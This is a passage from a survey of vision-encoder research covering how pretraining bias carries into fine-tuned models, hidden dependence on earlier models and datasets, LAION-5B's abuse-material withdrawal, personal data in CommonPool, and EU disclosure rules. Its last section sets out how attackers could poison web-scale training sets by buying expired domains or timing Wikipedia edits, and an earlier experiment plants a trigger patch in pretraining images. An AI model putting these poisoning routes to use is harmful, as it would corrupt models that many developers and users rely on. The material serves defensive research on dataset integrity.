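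The result also does not show that a developer with few labels can do without pretraining. "From scratch" here means only that the encoder had no separate training stage. The model that scored 44.4% learned from roughly 200 million images during joint training, with captions written by another vision-language model, and then from several million instructions. The leaf group has 1,600 training photographs. If it started from a model trained on that scale, someone else's joint training would serve as its pretraining.

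The group's task is also closer to ImageNet classification than to answering questions about charts. Longer encoder pretraining did not improve answers to questions about images, but it raised ImageNet accuracy by four points in the same experiment, so a group that only wants to name diseases may still benefit from it.

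## Bias carried from pretraining data into fine-tuned models

A fine-tuned model has inherited a bias if its predictions on the new task depend on a pattern in its pretraining data that it could not have learned from the task data. Suppose most diseased plants in a pretraining set were photographed in open fields, while the leaf group photographs all its leaves, healthy and diseased, on a white table. If the fine-tuned model classifies the same leaf as diseased more often when there is a field behind it, the bias came from pretraining. In the earlier greenhouse example, the model learned the link from the group's own photographs, so a different encoder might not have helped.

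The link between fields and disease is a spurious correlation, a cue that occurs with the right answer in the training data but has no bearing on it. Under-representation means the pretraining data contain few images of some kind, such as cassava leaves, so the model later does worse on them. A general lack of skill affects every kind of image. For example, the encoder may never have learned to detect fine spots.

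Changing only the suspected cue in an image can reveal a spurious correlation. If pasting a field behind a leaf changes the prediction, the model relies on the background. Under-representation in the pretraining data is harder to establish, because a performance gap between two groups may exist only because one group's images are more difficult. If a model does worse on cassava than on other crops, the test is to fine-tune a second encoder, pretrained on more cassava images, on the same task data and see whether the gap closes.

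### Planted patterns and natural biases

*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) uses a linear classifier to explain how fine-tuned models inherit bias. As in Kumar and colleagues' analysis of fine-tuning, every update is a multiple of a task image, so training can't change the weights in a direction that no task image contains. Suppose one input is 1 if the picture has a yellow mark and 0 otherwise, and pretraining has given it a weight of 3 towards "diseased". If no task photograph has a yellow mark, this input is always 0 during fine-tuning and its weight stays at 3. The σ function used in SigLIP's loss converts a healthy leaf's score of −2 into a 12% probability of disease. Adding a yellow mark raises the score to 1 and the probability to 73%.

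To test this in deep networks, Salman and colleagues added a yellow square to some of the photographs in ImageNet's dog classes, which are 118 of its 1,000 classes, without changing the labels. They pretrained one ResNet-18 on this version and another on clean ImageNet, then adapted both to new datasets that didn't contain the square. For each model, they measured how often adding the square to a correctly classified test image caused a misclassification. They used the clean model as a baseline because a square can cause mistakes just by covering part of an object.

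With a frozen encoder and a new last layer, the square caused more errors in the model pretrained on the altered images across the target datasets. Full fine-tuning weakened the effect but didn't remove it. The remaining effect may be partly specific to ResNet-18. The team also tested other architectures on one target dataset. All of them showed the effect with frozen encoders, but after full fine-tuning the square affected them all less than it affected ResNet-18.

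Adding the square to more of the dog images made the source model more sensitive to it but had no clear effect on the adapted model. The bias transferred even when only a small percentage of images had the square. Adding the square to task images of every class at the same rate removed the bias when all the weights could change, but some of it remained when the encoder was frozen.

Natural biases were more persistent. In one experiment, Salman and colleagues trained a source model to tell cats from dogs using COCO photographs in which people appeared with the dogs but never with the cats. They then fine-tuned it on 485 pictures of cats and 485 of dogs, none of which included people. A person in the picture still made the model more likely to predict "dog", whether or not the encoder was frozen during fine-tuning.

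The next experiment used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The source model learned to classify faces as young or old from 4,000 old men, 1,000 old women, 1,000 young men and 4,000 young women. The team then fine-tuned it on 10,000 other faces, with equal numbers of young and old people within each gender. Its predictions still depended on gender more than those of a control model pretrained on balanced data. This was true whether the encoder was frozen or updated, and even when the fine-tuning data had 2,500 faces in each of the four groups.

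The last experiments used ordinary ImageNet models, which tend to predict "tennis ball" when a picture contains a yellow circle and "chainlink fence" when it contains a chain-like pattern. Salman and colleagues fine-tuned such models on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, none of them tennis balls or fences. When they laid either pattern over the test images, the fine-tuned models' predictions shifted heavily towards particular classes, while the predictions of models trained from scratch stayed almost evenly spread. This shows that the sensitivity came from pretraining. To show that it came from the tennis-ball or fence class, they would also need to compare against a source model pretrained without that class.

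### Repair through the fine-tuning data

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, also found inherited bias, but they could usually reduce it. They updated all the weights of a ResNet-50 in every experiment. One source model was trained to tell men from women in CelebA, so its features were closely tied to gender. Three control models were trained to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned each model on 1,024 photographs to recognise one of 11 other attributes, and measured bias as the difference between women's and men's false-positive rates (how often the model predicts an attribute that a person doesn't have).

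The gender-trained model was more biased than the controls for earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes, but not for seven other attributes. The model inherited more bias when the attribute was more closely correlated with gender in the task data, and when it was harder to see than gender. More task data reduced the inherited bias, and the gender-trained and control models became equally biased after about 512 photographs for earrings and about 4,096 for eye bags. Models trained from scratch were less biased than either when photographs were scarce, but also much less accurate.

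Wang and Russakovsky then varied the mix of people in the fine-tuning data. In the hardest case, women made up 20% of the people with eye bags in both the training and test photographs. They used MoCo, a self-supervised encoder, as the source model and kept the number of training photographs at 1,024.

| Women among people with eye bags, in training | AUC | False-positive rate, women minus men |
|---|---|---|
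| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 |

A developer who can't collect new photographs can reweight the existing ones in the loss. This worked less well, reducing the difference from −0.45 to −0.17 at the 40% setting. On COCO, raising women's share of the pictures with chairs from 20% to 40% reduced the difference from −0.024 to −0.002 without lowering accuracy.

These figures show that modest changes to the task data can reduce a model's total bias, but not how much of that bias came from pretraining. Task data in which 80% of the people with eye bags are men also teaches the model to associate eye bags with men.

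The tests of under-representation isolate inherited bias better. Wang and Russakovsky used pairs of attributes to stand for two appearances of one object, such as blond and brown hair for "light hair". After the same fine-tuning on 128 photographs, models pretrained only on the first appearance had an AUC on the second that was 0.124 lower than that of models pretrained on the second. Raising the second appearance's share of the positive examples in the fine-tuning data from 10% to 30% closed the gap for six of 12 pairs with 128 photographs, and for eight of 12 with 1,024.

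They also tested recognition of 15 household objects in Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from homes around the world. After fine-tuning on 128 images, 13 from Dollar Street and the rest from COCO, a model pretrained on ImageNet scored 8.4%, and one pretrained on GeoDE, a geographically diverse set, scored 13.1%. With 26 Dollar Street images, the ImageNet model scored 21.7%. It makes sense that more geographically diverse data helped, but the scores are hard to interpret. A prediction counted as correct if the object was among the model's top five labels, so five random guesses from the 15 objects would succeed a third of the time, more often than any of these models did.

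### Do supervised models keep more of their bias?

Ranjit, Ray and colleagues (2023), in *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning*, studied embeddings instead of predictions. They collected sets of photographs, such as men with cars, women with cars and cars alone, and ranked pairs of sets by the similarity of their embeddings in a model. Their bias transfer score is the correlation between the rankings before and after fine-tuning. A score of 1 means fine-tuning left the order unchanged.

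| Pretrained model | Trained on | Score after COCO | Score after Open Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet labels, 1,000 classes | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels, 1,000 classes | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| BiT ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels, 21,000 classes | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 400 million captioned images | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| SimCLR ResNet-50 | ImageNet images, no labels | 0.82 | 0.67 |
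| MoCo ResNet-50 | ImageNet images, no labels | 0.37 | 0.27 |

Five of the six models kept less of their old ranking after fine-tuning on Open Images than after fine-tuning on COCO, which is much smaller. This fits Wang and Russakovsky's finding that models inherit less bias from pretraining when they are fine-tuned on more data.

Ranjit and colleagues conclude that supervised models trained on large datasets, such as the 21,000-class ImageNet, keep more of their bias than self-supervised models. The evidence that labels themselves make bias last longer is weak. Of the two self-supervised models, MoCo fits the pattern, but SimCLR kept about as much bias as the supervised BiT after fine-tuning on COCO. BiT had also trained on far more images than either. The fairest comparison is between the three ResNet-50s trained on the same 1.3 million images, where the supervised model kept more bias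 than MoCo on both datasets but more than SimCLR on only one.

A high score means only that a model's associations kept their order, not that the model is biased. A separate test measured how much more closely the embeddings linked men with surfboards and women with fashion items than the reverse. Fine-tuning on Open Images strengthened this link in BiT (from 0.74 to 1.04) and weakened it in CLIP (from 1.03 to 0.58). In the ordinary ResNet-50, a similar link between men and cars grew from 0.11 to 0.37, so fine-tuning can itself add biases.

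### CLIP encoders and the models built on them

In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) tested 131 CLIP models, which learn from captioned images, trained on 26 datasets. They measured, in standard deviations, how much closer a model's embeddings place one group than another to pleasant words and images. The choice of pretraining dataset significantly affected this score, while architecture, model size and dataset size did not.

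Models trained on data that a neural network had selected for quality scored highest, 0.61 above models trained on CC-12M, in which people's names had been replaced with a generic word. Ghate and colleagues infer that filtering for performance makes social bias worse. But their combined analysis includes harmless associations, such as flowers being more pleasant than insects, and more accurate models learned those more strongly, so part of the increase may reflect better models. Models trained on most other web datasets scored 0.31 to 0.40 above those trained on CC-12M, with little difference between LAION (0.33) and the more carefully filtered DataComp (0.36).

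Biases in a model's embeddings can reach users directly when the model is used without fine-tuning. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared associations in the embeddings of CLIP and BLIP-2 with the results of zero-shot searches and found that the biases carried over into the search results.

The evidence is less clear once developers attach an encoder to a language model. Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, connected each of ten CLIP encoders of similar accuracy to the same language model. They froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the small network between them. They calculated 28 correlations between the encoders' social biases and the biases the finished models showed when answering questions and writing captions. The strongest was 0.61, and none was statistically significant.

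Ramos and colleagues explain this by convergence. The encoders' patterns of similarity between images had an average similarity to one another of 0.940 before training and 0.994 after the connecting network. Their conclusion that pretraining bias is largely irrelevant to downstream bias is stronger than the data support. With ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also compares encoders with each other, so it can't detect a bias that all ten share.

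Ramos and colleagues clustered the embeddings, scored each cluster separately, and found that the encoders' bias scores also depended on which images were used. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias on a whole dataset had the highest on pictures containing guitars. A single overall score may therefore be a poor guide to bias in a particular downstream task.

A correlation between a model's accuracy and its pretraining data may reflect a pattern that other datasets share. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* examines how often concepts occur together in LAION's captions. It also tests LLaVA, a vision-language model, trained on top of a CLIP encoder pretrained on LAION-400M. On two sets of visual questions, accuracy was 15 points higher for the concept pairs most strongly associated in the captions than for the least associated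 (correlations of 0.70 and 0.62). The pattern was almost the same with OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on different data. The paper suggests that web datasets may share these associations, but the language model could also have learned them from text, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### When good task data are enough

Wang and Russakovsky advise developers to use whichever pretrained model performs best, as long as they choose the fine-tuning data carefully. That advice depends on five premises:

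1. The developer knows which cue could mislead the model.
2. The task data contain that cue, in combinations that make it useless for predicting the answer.
3. Training can change the weights that respond to the cue.
4. There are enough examples to change them.
5. The correction also works on images unlike those examples, without causing new errors.

Some cues in training data are invisible to people, so developers can't balance them. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, found that image compression and camera settings vary slightly with the subject of a picture in ImageNet and LAION, and that encoders learn to use the traces these leave in the pixels. To test the cause, they assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 compression settings and varied how often its images used that setting. The more consistently classes were paired with their settings, the more compression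 affected the predictions of a ResNet-50 trained on those images. The model also became better at detecting resizing and camera make, which the team had not tied to the classes.

Encoders in the DINO family were less sensitive to these traces. Their training methods may explain this better than the absence of labels does, because a supervised ResNet-50 also became much less sensitive when Stojnić and colleagues trained it with the blurring, colour changes and greyscale images that DINOv2 uses. They also trained an extra linear layer to hide compression settings in a finished encoder, which reduced sensitivity to other traces as well and kept ImageNet accuracy about the same. They leave open how much the traces affect downstream tasks. Developers could inherit this bias without knowing it, but nobody has yet measured how often they do.

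Task data may lack a known cue, and the number of images matters only if they contain it. About 4,000 CelebA photographs were enough to even out the bias in detecting eye bags because every photograph shows a man or a woman, so each one can correct a feature tied to gender. Training on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images didn't remove the response to fences because CIFAR-10 lacks the examples needed to change the model's response to chain-like patterns.

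Freezing the encoder rules out most ways to correct its bias. When Mohamud and Brink retrained only the output layer of a network to read the right digit in a pair, the network still relied heavily on the left one, even though the two were unrelated. Developers can instead try to erase a known attribute from the frozen embeddings, but *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) found that nonlinear classifiers could still recover some demographic information from chest X-ray embeddings after a method that removes only linear traces had been applied.

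Wang and Russakovsky think frozen layers probably explain why Salman and colleagues found bias so persistent. That fits the yellow square bias, which full fine-tuning removed once the task data included the square, but not the CelebA experiment. There, some bias remained even though the cue was known, the 10,000 task images were balanced and all the weights could change. One possible reason is that the source and target tasks were the same. A model that can already sort young faces from old ones starts with a low loss, so fine-tuning may change its features very little. Wang and Russakovsky's source model had learned a different task. Fine-tuning one biased source model on both related and unrelated tasks would test this explanation.

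Fine-tuning can also reduce a bias only on images similar to those used in training. The word co-occurrence study fine-tuned all of CLIP on ImageNet photographs with small, often out-of-place objects pasted in. On new photographs edited in the same way, the accuracy gap between common and rare combinations fell from 10 points to 1. On fully computer-generated scenes, fine-tuning on the edited photographs helped barely more than fine-tuning on unedited ones.

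*Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) reports that vision-language models often give an animal's usual number of legs when a picture shows a different number. Two Qwen2.5-VL models scored 0% on such pictures. After training on simple drawings of birds and four-legged animals, they scored between 22% and 35%, depending on the model and training method. Gains were smaller and inconsistent on pictures of other objects that differed from their usual form.

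Fine-tuning on a more varied set of examples can correct a wider range of spurious correlations. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-11B-vision on many kinds of spurious correlation and tested it on kinds it had not seen. Accuracy on the unseen kinds rose from 39.2% to 79.1%, but accuracy on ordinary images fell from 73.4% to 56.8%. Mixing ordinary images into the training data recovered much of that loss but reduced the gain on spurious correlations.

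Fine-tuning without such planning can reduce or increase bias. In *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification* (2025), full fine-tuning narrowed the gaps between demographic groups for one model, GLoRIA, and widened them for the others. A hospital would have to measure those gaps on its own patients before and after fine-tuning to know whether they had narrowed or widened.

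## Hidden dependence on earlier models and datasets

Fine-tuned models inherit bias through their pretrained weights. An earlier model can also influence a later one without sharing any weights, if developers used the earlier model to help select training images, write captions or set the targets that the later model learned to match.

Developers create this dependence in four common ways. They select training images using an earlier model's embeddings, have an earlier model write captions, or distil a large model into a smaller one. They also download images from an index, a dataset of links and captions that someone else compiled, often with the help of models.

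### Images selected by an earlier encoder

To build DINOv3's training set, Meta clustered its pool of Instagram images by their DINOv2 embeddings, so DINOv2 affected which images DINOv3 was trained on. DINOv3 contains no weights from DINOv2, and the largest models in the two families have different embedding sizes (1,536 numbers for DINOv2 and 4,096 for DINOv3). Siméoni and colleagues also based DINOv3's retrieval method on the one Meta had used to build DINOv2's training set. Searching for similar images requires an encoder, so at least one earlier model helped to choose DINOv2's images.

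Selecting training images with an earlier encoder can pass its blind spots on to a new one. Suppose a developer uses the earlier encoder to cluster images, then takes 200 from every cluster. If the encoder separates leaf rust from leaf blight, the new training set gets 200 images of each. If it puts both in one cluster that is 95% blight, the set gets about 190 images of blight and 10 of rust. The new encoder may then recognise rust poorly, and no one could find the cause by examining its design alone.

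The choice of encoder used to select DINOv3's training images may have affected the model. Meta's experiment compared ways of selecting images and showed that selection mattered, but it didn't compare encoders. Selecting images from one pool with two encoders, then training the same network on each selection, would show how much the choice of encoder matters.

Captioned datasets can have the same dependence. Because CLIP filtered LAION-400M, any model trained on that dataset depends on CLIP's similarity scores.

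### Captions written by another model

Brown and colleagues write that they "use no external pretrained models" in their comparison of vision-language designs. They trained every encoder and language model themselves, but the captions for the joint training came from Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a vision-language model from Alibaba.

For each captioned image, the model learns to predict the words that Qwen wrote, so it can pick up Qwen's vocabulary, errors and omissions. If Qwen called every brown spot on a leaf "blight", the new model would learn to do the same. Some imitation is certain, because matching Qwen's captions lowers the loss, but a comparison of designs can't show how often the finished models repeat Qwen's mistakes.

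Every design trained on Qwen's captions, so the captions don't undermine the comparison between models with and without an encoder. They may have skewed the comparison with pretrained encoders at equal lifetime compute. Brown and colleagues pretrained those encoders on the original web data, which left less compute for training on Qwen's captions. If Qwen's captions were better than the web's, this would have favoured the encoder trained from scratch. It can't explain the whole result, because that encoder was also competitive when pretraining compute wasn't counted. Brown and colleagues' measure of lifetime compute also excludes the compute used to train Qwen.

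Even a project that is careful about copyright can depend on an earlier model's training data. Cooper (2024), in *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness*, describes image generators trained on Creative Commons images with machine-written captions. The licences cover the images but not the data used to train the captioning model.

### Distillation from a teacher

Distillation can pass on more of an earlier model than data selection or captioning can, because the small model learns to match the teacher's output on every training image. Siméoni and colleagues froze the 6.7-billion-weight DINOv3 and trained smaller versions to match its outputs for a million steps, then for another 250,000 with a falling learning rate. Running the teacher takes a lot of compute, so they ran it once on each batch and shared the outputs among several students training in parallel.

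Useful abilities clearly pass from teacher to student this way, since the 300-million-weight student nearly matches its teacher on segmentation. Faults probably do too. If the teacher gives two leaf diseases the same embedding, the loss pushes the student to do the same. But similar benchmark scores don't show that teacher and student make the same mistakes, and the student can only copy behaviour that the teacher shows on the training images.

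Some encoders learn from several earlier models. AM-RADIO, which Siméoni and colleagues tested against DINOv3, learned from DINOv2, from two encoders trained on captions, and from the segmentation model SAM.

If the leaf group downloads the 86-million-weight DINOv3, it loads one set of weights. Those weights depend on the 6.7-billion-weight teacher, on images chosen with DINOv2, and on whichever encoder helped choose DINOv2's images. The group could fine-tune the model successfully without knowing about any of them.

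### Indexes that many models share

LAION, a non-profit research organisation, publishes indexes of images instead of the images themselves. Each entry contains a link to an image and the text that accompanied it. LAION took the entries, more than 5.85 billion of them, from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Users run a program to download the images from the original websites.

LAION released its largest index, LAION-5B, in 2022. Its creators intended it for research and advised against using it in deployed systems without careful investigation. Companies still used parts of it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025, *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*).

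Vision encoders depend on these indexes too. OpenCLIP, an open-source project to reproduce CLIP, trained its models on LAION data, and other developers build on such encoders. The LLaVA model in the word co-occurrence study used a CLIP encoder pretrained on LAION-400M. Its visual training therefore depends on LAION-400M and, through it, on Common Crawl and the CLIP model that filtered the dataset.

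An index passes on the images and captions themselves, with their gaps and errors. The evidence that this affects later models is stronger than the evidence for selection or captioning. Ghate and colleagues found that the choice of pretraining dataset significantly affected social bias in CLIP models. Hong and colleagues cite research in which Stable Diffusion and Imagen produced almost exact copies of training images when given the original captions.

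### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The investigation compared images with databases of known material, searched for similar images and ran classifiers. It found many hundreds of known abuse images, along with new candidates that outside organisations then verified.

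LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and urged everyone who had a copy to delete or clean it. On 30 August 2024, it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion pairs. LAION (2024) reports that it identified the links without opening them, by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from a file or a web address. Child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada supplied about 16 million hashes, and Thiel supplied more. LAION removed the 2,236 entries that matched, including the 1,008 links that Thiel had found still working. It also removed links from a list of 399 that Human Rights Watch had reported for possibly exposing children's private information.

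LAION then removed about 65 million more entries that both an image classifier and a keyword filter had marked as suspicious. Because of these extra removals, anyone with an old copy can delete every entry missing from the new index without learning which of the millions of deleted entries led to abuse material. A stricter version of Re-LAION-5B leaves out about 176 million entries, including most of the pornography.

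LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the number of links to suspected abuse material known to its partners, and says that many of the links were probably dead. The true number could be higher, because hash matching can find only images that somebody has already catalogued, and the kinds of hash LAION used change completely if a website resizes or recompresses the picture. For the same reasons, the figure does not refute claims of many thousands of links, although LAION argues that it does.

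After LAION withdrew the index, other people still held copies, and models already trained on the images were unchanged. Training turns each image into small changes spread across a model's weights, and deleting a link doesn't reverse those changes. A developer who fine-tunes an old LAION-trained encoder today still starts from weights computed with the original index. The Stanford report treats trained models as a separate problem and makes separate recommendations for altering and hosting them.

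Some such models may not have learned from abuse images, because many developers used only part of the index and some links may have been dead when they downloaded it. The 1,008 working links were about one in every 5.8 million in the index, so they probably had a negligible effect on an encoder's embeddings of ordinary objects. Image generators are a greater concern because they can reproduce individual training images. Hong and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning can make a generator leak more of what it memorised, so a developer can't assume that further training will remove the problem.

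### Personal data in CommonPool

Removing links from one index leaves other indexes unchanged. Like LAION-5B, CommonPool, the pool of 12.8 billion captioned images from which DataComp-1B was selected, comes from Common Crawl, and its creators say the two overlap substantially. People had downloaded the DataComp datasets about 2.2 million times when Hong and colleagues wrote their paper.

Hong and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1% of CommonPool in April 2025 and searched it for personal information. They used software to find likely cases, then checked them by hand. They found credit cards with security codes, passports, driving licences, social security numbers and children's birth certificates. Some photographs also contained metadata that gave the exact place where they were taken, sometimes with a full name.

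A keyword search for job applications found 3,770 possible matches, of which 3,634 were still available and 805 of those showed legible documents that weren't obviously fake. Hong and colleagues matched 168 of these documents to real people, mostly through LinkedIn profiles that agreed on at least three details. Scaling up from the 0.1% sample, they estimate that CommonPool contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such documents. The true total is probably higher, because the search missed some documents and not everyone has a public profile.

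CommonPool's download program blurs faces by default, using boxes drawn by a face detector, but users can switch the blurring off. Hong and colleagues ran a second detector on 100,000 images and confirmed by hand that 854 of them contained human faces although the first detector had found none. That implies that the whole pool has 100 to 119 million images with unblurred faces. Most of these faces cover less than 400 square pixels, so they would often be hard to identify from the picture alone.

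The audit shows that the index leads to personal data, but not that any particular model can reproduce it. It covers the unfiltered pool, so it doesn't show how much of that data reached DataComp-1B. However, the two filters that produced DataComp-1B weren't designed to remove personal data.

### Link rot

Link rot is the gradual failure of links as websites close, move or block access. Every image in CommonPool was available when its creators built the index in March 2023. By April 2025, 21.4% of the links that Hong and colleagues tried had failed. At a constant rate, that is a loss of about 11% a year.

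About 35% of the failures were dead links. In another 19%, the website denied access. Some of those images still opened in a browser, so the site owners had apparently blocked the download program. Failures can also come from the downloader's own connection, so two teams may get different images even on the same day.

Suppose one team downloaded CommonPool in March 2023 and another in April 2025. Both would say they trained on CommonPool, but the second team would be missing about a fifth of the images. The missing images tended to be larger, contain more faces and match their captions slightly better than those that remained. A rare subject could disappear almost completely if most of its pictures were on one website. For example, if photographs of a cassava disease came mainly from a university page that closed between the two downloads, only the first team's model would have learned from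 them.

Link rot also limits later audits. If a link no longer works, an investigator in 2025 can't use it to inspect an image that a model learned from in 2023, although the index still contains the caption and address. A working link may lead to a different image, because a website's owner can replace the picture at that address. Comparing content hashes can detect such a change.

### What documentation can establish

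Provenance is the record of where data or weights came from and what people did to them. Dataset creators usually provide it in a datasheet. *DataComp* (2023) warns in its datasheet that CommonPool is "highly likely" to contain sensitive data and that people may remain identifiable after face blurring. The audit confirmed this, but developers couldn't learn from the datasheet how many passports or unblurred faces to expect, because finding that out required a search of the images.

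A datasheet also can't control what people do with the data. CommonPool's creators say they intended it for academic research and don't endorse its use in deployed models, but the index's licence allows commercial use.

A model card is a short document that a developer publishes with a model, usually describing its intended uses, test results and training data. The developer can choose whether to name in it a teacher model, a captioning model or an encoder used to select training data. Users mostly have to trust the card. A digital signature on the weights can confirm who released them, but not which data and earlier models were used to produce them.

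Outsiders can check a claim about training data only if they can inspect the data. Stanford could investigate LAION-5B because LAION had published the index. Siméoni and colleagues report that Instagram's content moderation had already screened DINOv3's images, but the public can't repeat the Stanford search on them without an index. A lack of reported problems in a private dataset is therefore weak evidence that it has none.

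The EU's AI Act requires anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. The requirement doesn't cover a leaf-disease classifier, which isn't a general-purpose model, and it may not cover an encoder that only produces embeddings.

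The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027, and may leave gaps if they explain why the information is missing or too burdensome to recover. The EU's AI Office began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). It sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, 2026). An incomplete summary can bring a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Recent amendments postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but not this duty.

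The template covers some kinds of dependence much better than others.

| Use of an earlier model or dataset | What the summary must disclose |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model's weights | The model's name, if it is a general-purpose model already on the EU market |
| Selecting images with a model's embeddings | No model name; only the general approach, and only for large public datasets used in part |
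| Having a model write image captions | Nothing |
| Distilling a model | The model's name if it is a general-purpose model on the market, otherwise information about it |
| Downloading images from a public index | The index's name if it is large, otherwise a general description |

The most surprising gap concerns captions. The template's question about synthetic data covers models trained directly on another model's outputs, but it exempts the use of AI to "clean or enrich data", such as by writing text descriptions of images. Yet a vision-language model trained on Qwen's captions is trained directly on Qwen's outputs. A regulator could argue that this is distillation, but the wording of the exemption favours the developer.

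The template defines a public dataset as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type used in training. For a model trained on a billion public images, the threshold is 30 million. The developer wouldn't have to name ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs, even if those photographs were used in a tenth of the training steps, as they were for DINOv3. The developer also has to give only a broad range for the total number of images, and the top range covers everything above a billion.

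The Commission hopes these summaries will help downstream developers judge how diverse a model's training data is. The summaries can at least reveal that two models share a large index, but not whether a particular image was in the training set, because developers don't have to list individual works in the template and the AI Office doesn't check for them. A developer who names LAION-5B also doesn't have to state when the images were downloaded, so readers can't tell which links still worked at the time.

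## Poisoned pretraining data

Anyone who controls a website can replace an image whose address is listed in LAION-5B or CommonPool, which changes the training set without changing the index. The danger depends on whether attackers can get hostile examples into the data and on what those examples do to a model trained on them. Researchers had already studied the effects in hundreds of papers, but they assumed that an attacker could alter the data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an attacker really could.

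### Changed content behind old links

They call their first route split-view poisoning, because the people who compile an index and the people who later download from it see different content at the same address. Domain names are rented, so an attacker doesn't have to break into a website. When an owner stops paying, anyone can register the name and decide what its addresses return. The index still pairs each address with the original caption, but anyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the new owner's picture.

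In 2022, Carlini and colleagues checked ten datasets that link to images, three of faces and seven with captions. All ten included images on expired domains that were for sale. For $1,000, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. A table in the same paper gives lower figures, from 0.01% to 0.61%. For LAION-400M, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images, or about 40,000.

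Older datasets were more exposed. About 6.5% of the images in PubFig, a set of faces from 2010, were on expired domains, compared with 0.7% in LAION-400M, from 2021. But even on the day COYO-700M was released, $1,000 would have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images, because some domains had lapsed while the index was being compiled, which took nearly a year.

Buying an expired domain helps an attacker only if people still download the dataset. To check whether they do, the team bought six expired domains from each dataset, returned an error message in place of every image, and logged the requests. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

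They found no sign that anyone had done this. They searched for domains that had changed both owner and images. CC-3M had one, and its new owner was showing advertisements. LAION-400M had none, although about 183 million of its 408 million images had changed in some way by August 2022. The search is weak evidence about the years since. Link rot has continued, so attackers probably have more expired domains to choose from now.

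### Timed edits before a snapshot

The second route, frontrunning, exploits datasets built from periodic snapshots of a site that anyone can edit. Wikipedia's volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but if Wikipedia copies an article during those minutes, the snapshot keeps the vandalised version permanently. The copying follows a regular schedule, so an attacker can estimate when it will reach a given article.

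Carlini and colleagues studied past edits without making any of their own. They estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of the articles in an English Wikipedia snapshot, and a median of 8.2% across the other languages they studied. These figures ignore the limits and bans that Wikipedia would impose on anyone making so many edits, so they show that an attacker could time edits to enter a snapshot, but not that an attack of that size is likely. The risk is mainly to language models, though vision models have some exposure because some captioned datasets link to images in Wikipedia articles.

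Wikipedia could make it much harder for attackers to time malicious edits to its snapshots. Copying articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 90% of them from a single malicious edit. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted moderators before releasing it. Volunteers undo about half of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day.

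### Content hashes and what they cost

The proposed defence against changed links is for the index to include a hash of each original image, computed with a function such as SHA-256. The download program hashes each file it receives and discards the file if the two hashes differ. Finding a different image with the same SHA-256 hash isn't feasible, so an attacker who buys the domain can't get a substitute image past the check.

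Harmless changes also fail the check, because resizing or recompressing a photograph completely changes its hash. The team had the original files of CC-3M from 2018 and tried all 3.3 million links again in 2023. About 2.9 million still returned an image, but only 1.1 million of those images matched their original hash. A developer who enforced the check would have lost 1.8 million usable images, probably almost all of them harmless. Perceptual hashes, which are similar for similar-looking pictures, would keep more of these images, but attackers can design pictures to match them.

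Before Carlini and colleagues' work, only PubFig and another face dataset, FaceScrub, published cryptographic hashes, and most of the programs people used to download them did not check the hashes. Six more datasets then added hashes: CC-3M, CC-12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. Carlini and colleagues also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program behind about three-quarters of the requests they logged. The check is optional, so it protects only developers who switch it on and accept losing the images that fail it. When they revised the paper, three large web datasets released after its first version had no hashes.

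A hash also can't show that an image was safe when it was indexed. If hostile content is already on a page when the compilers index it, that content will pass the hash check. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studies this problem in text datasets, looking at material that outsiders add to other people's web pages and whether it survives data filtering. Companies that keep their own copies of images avoid changed links but still have to trust the original uploads. DINOv3's pool, for example, came from public Instagram posts, which anyone with an account can make.

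### What a few hostile pairs can do

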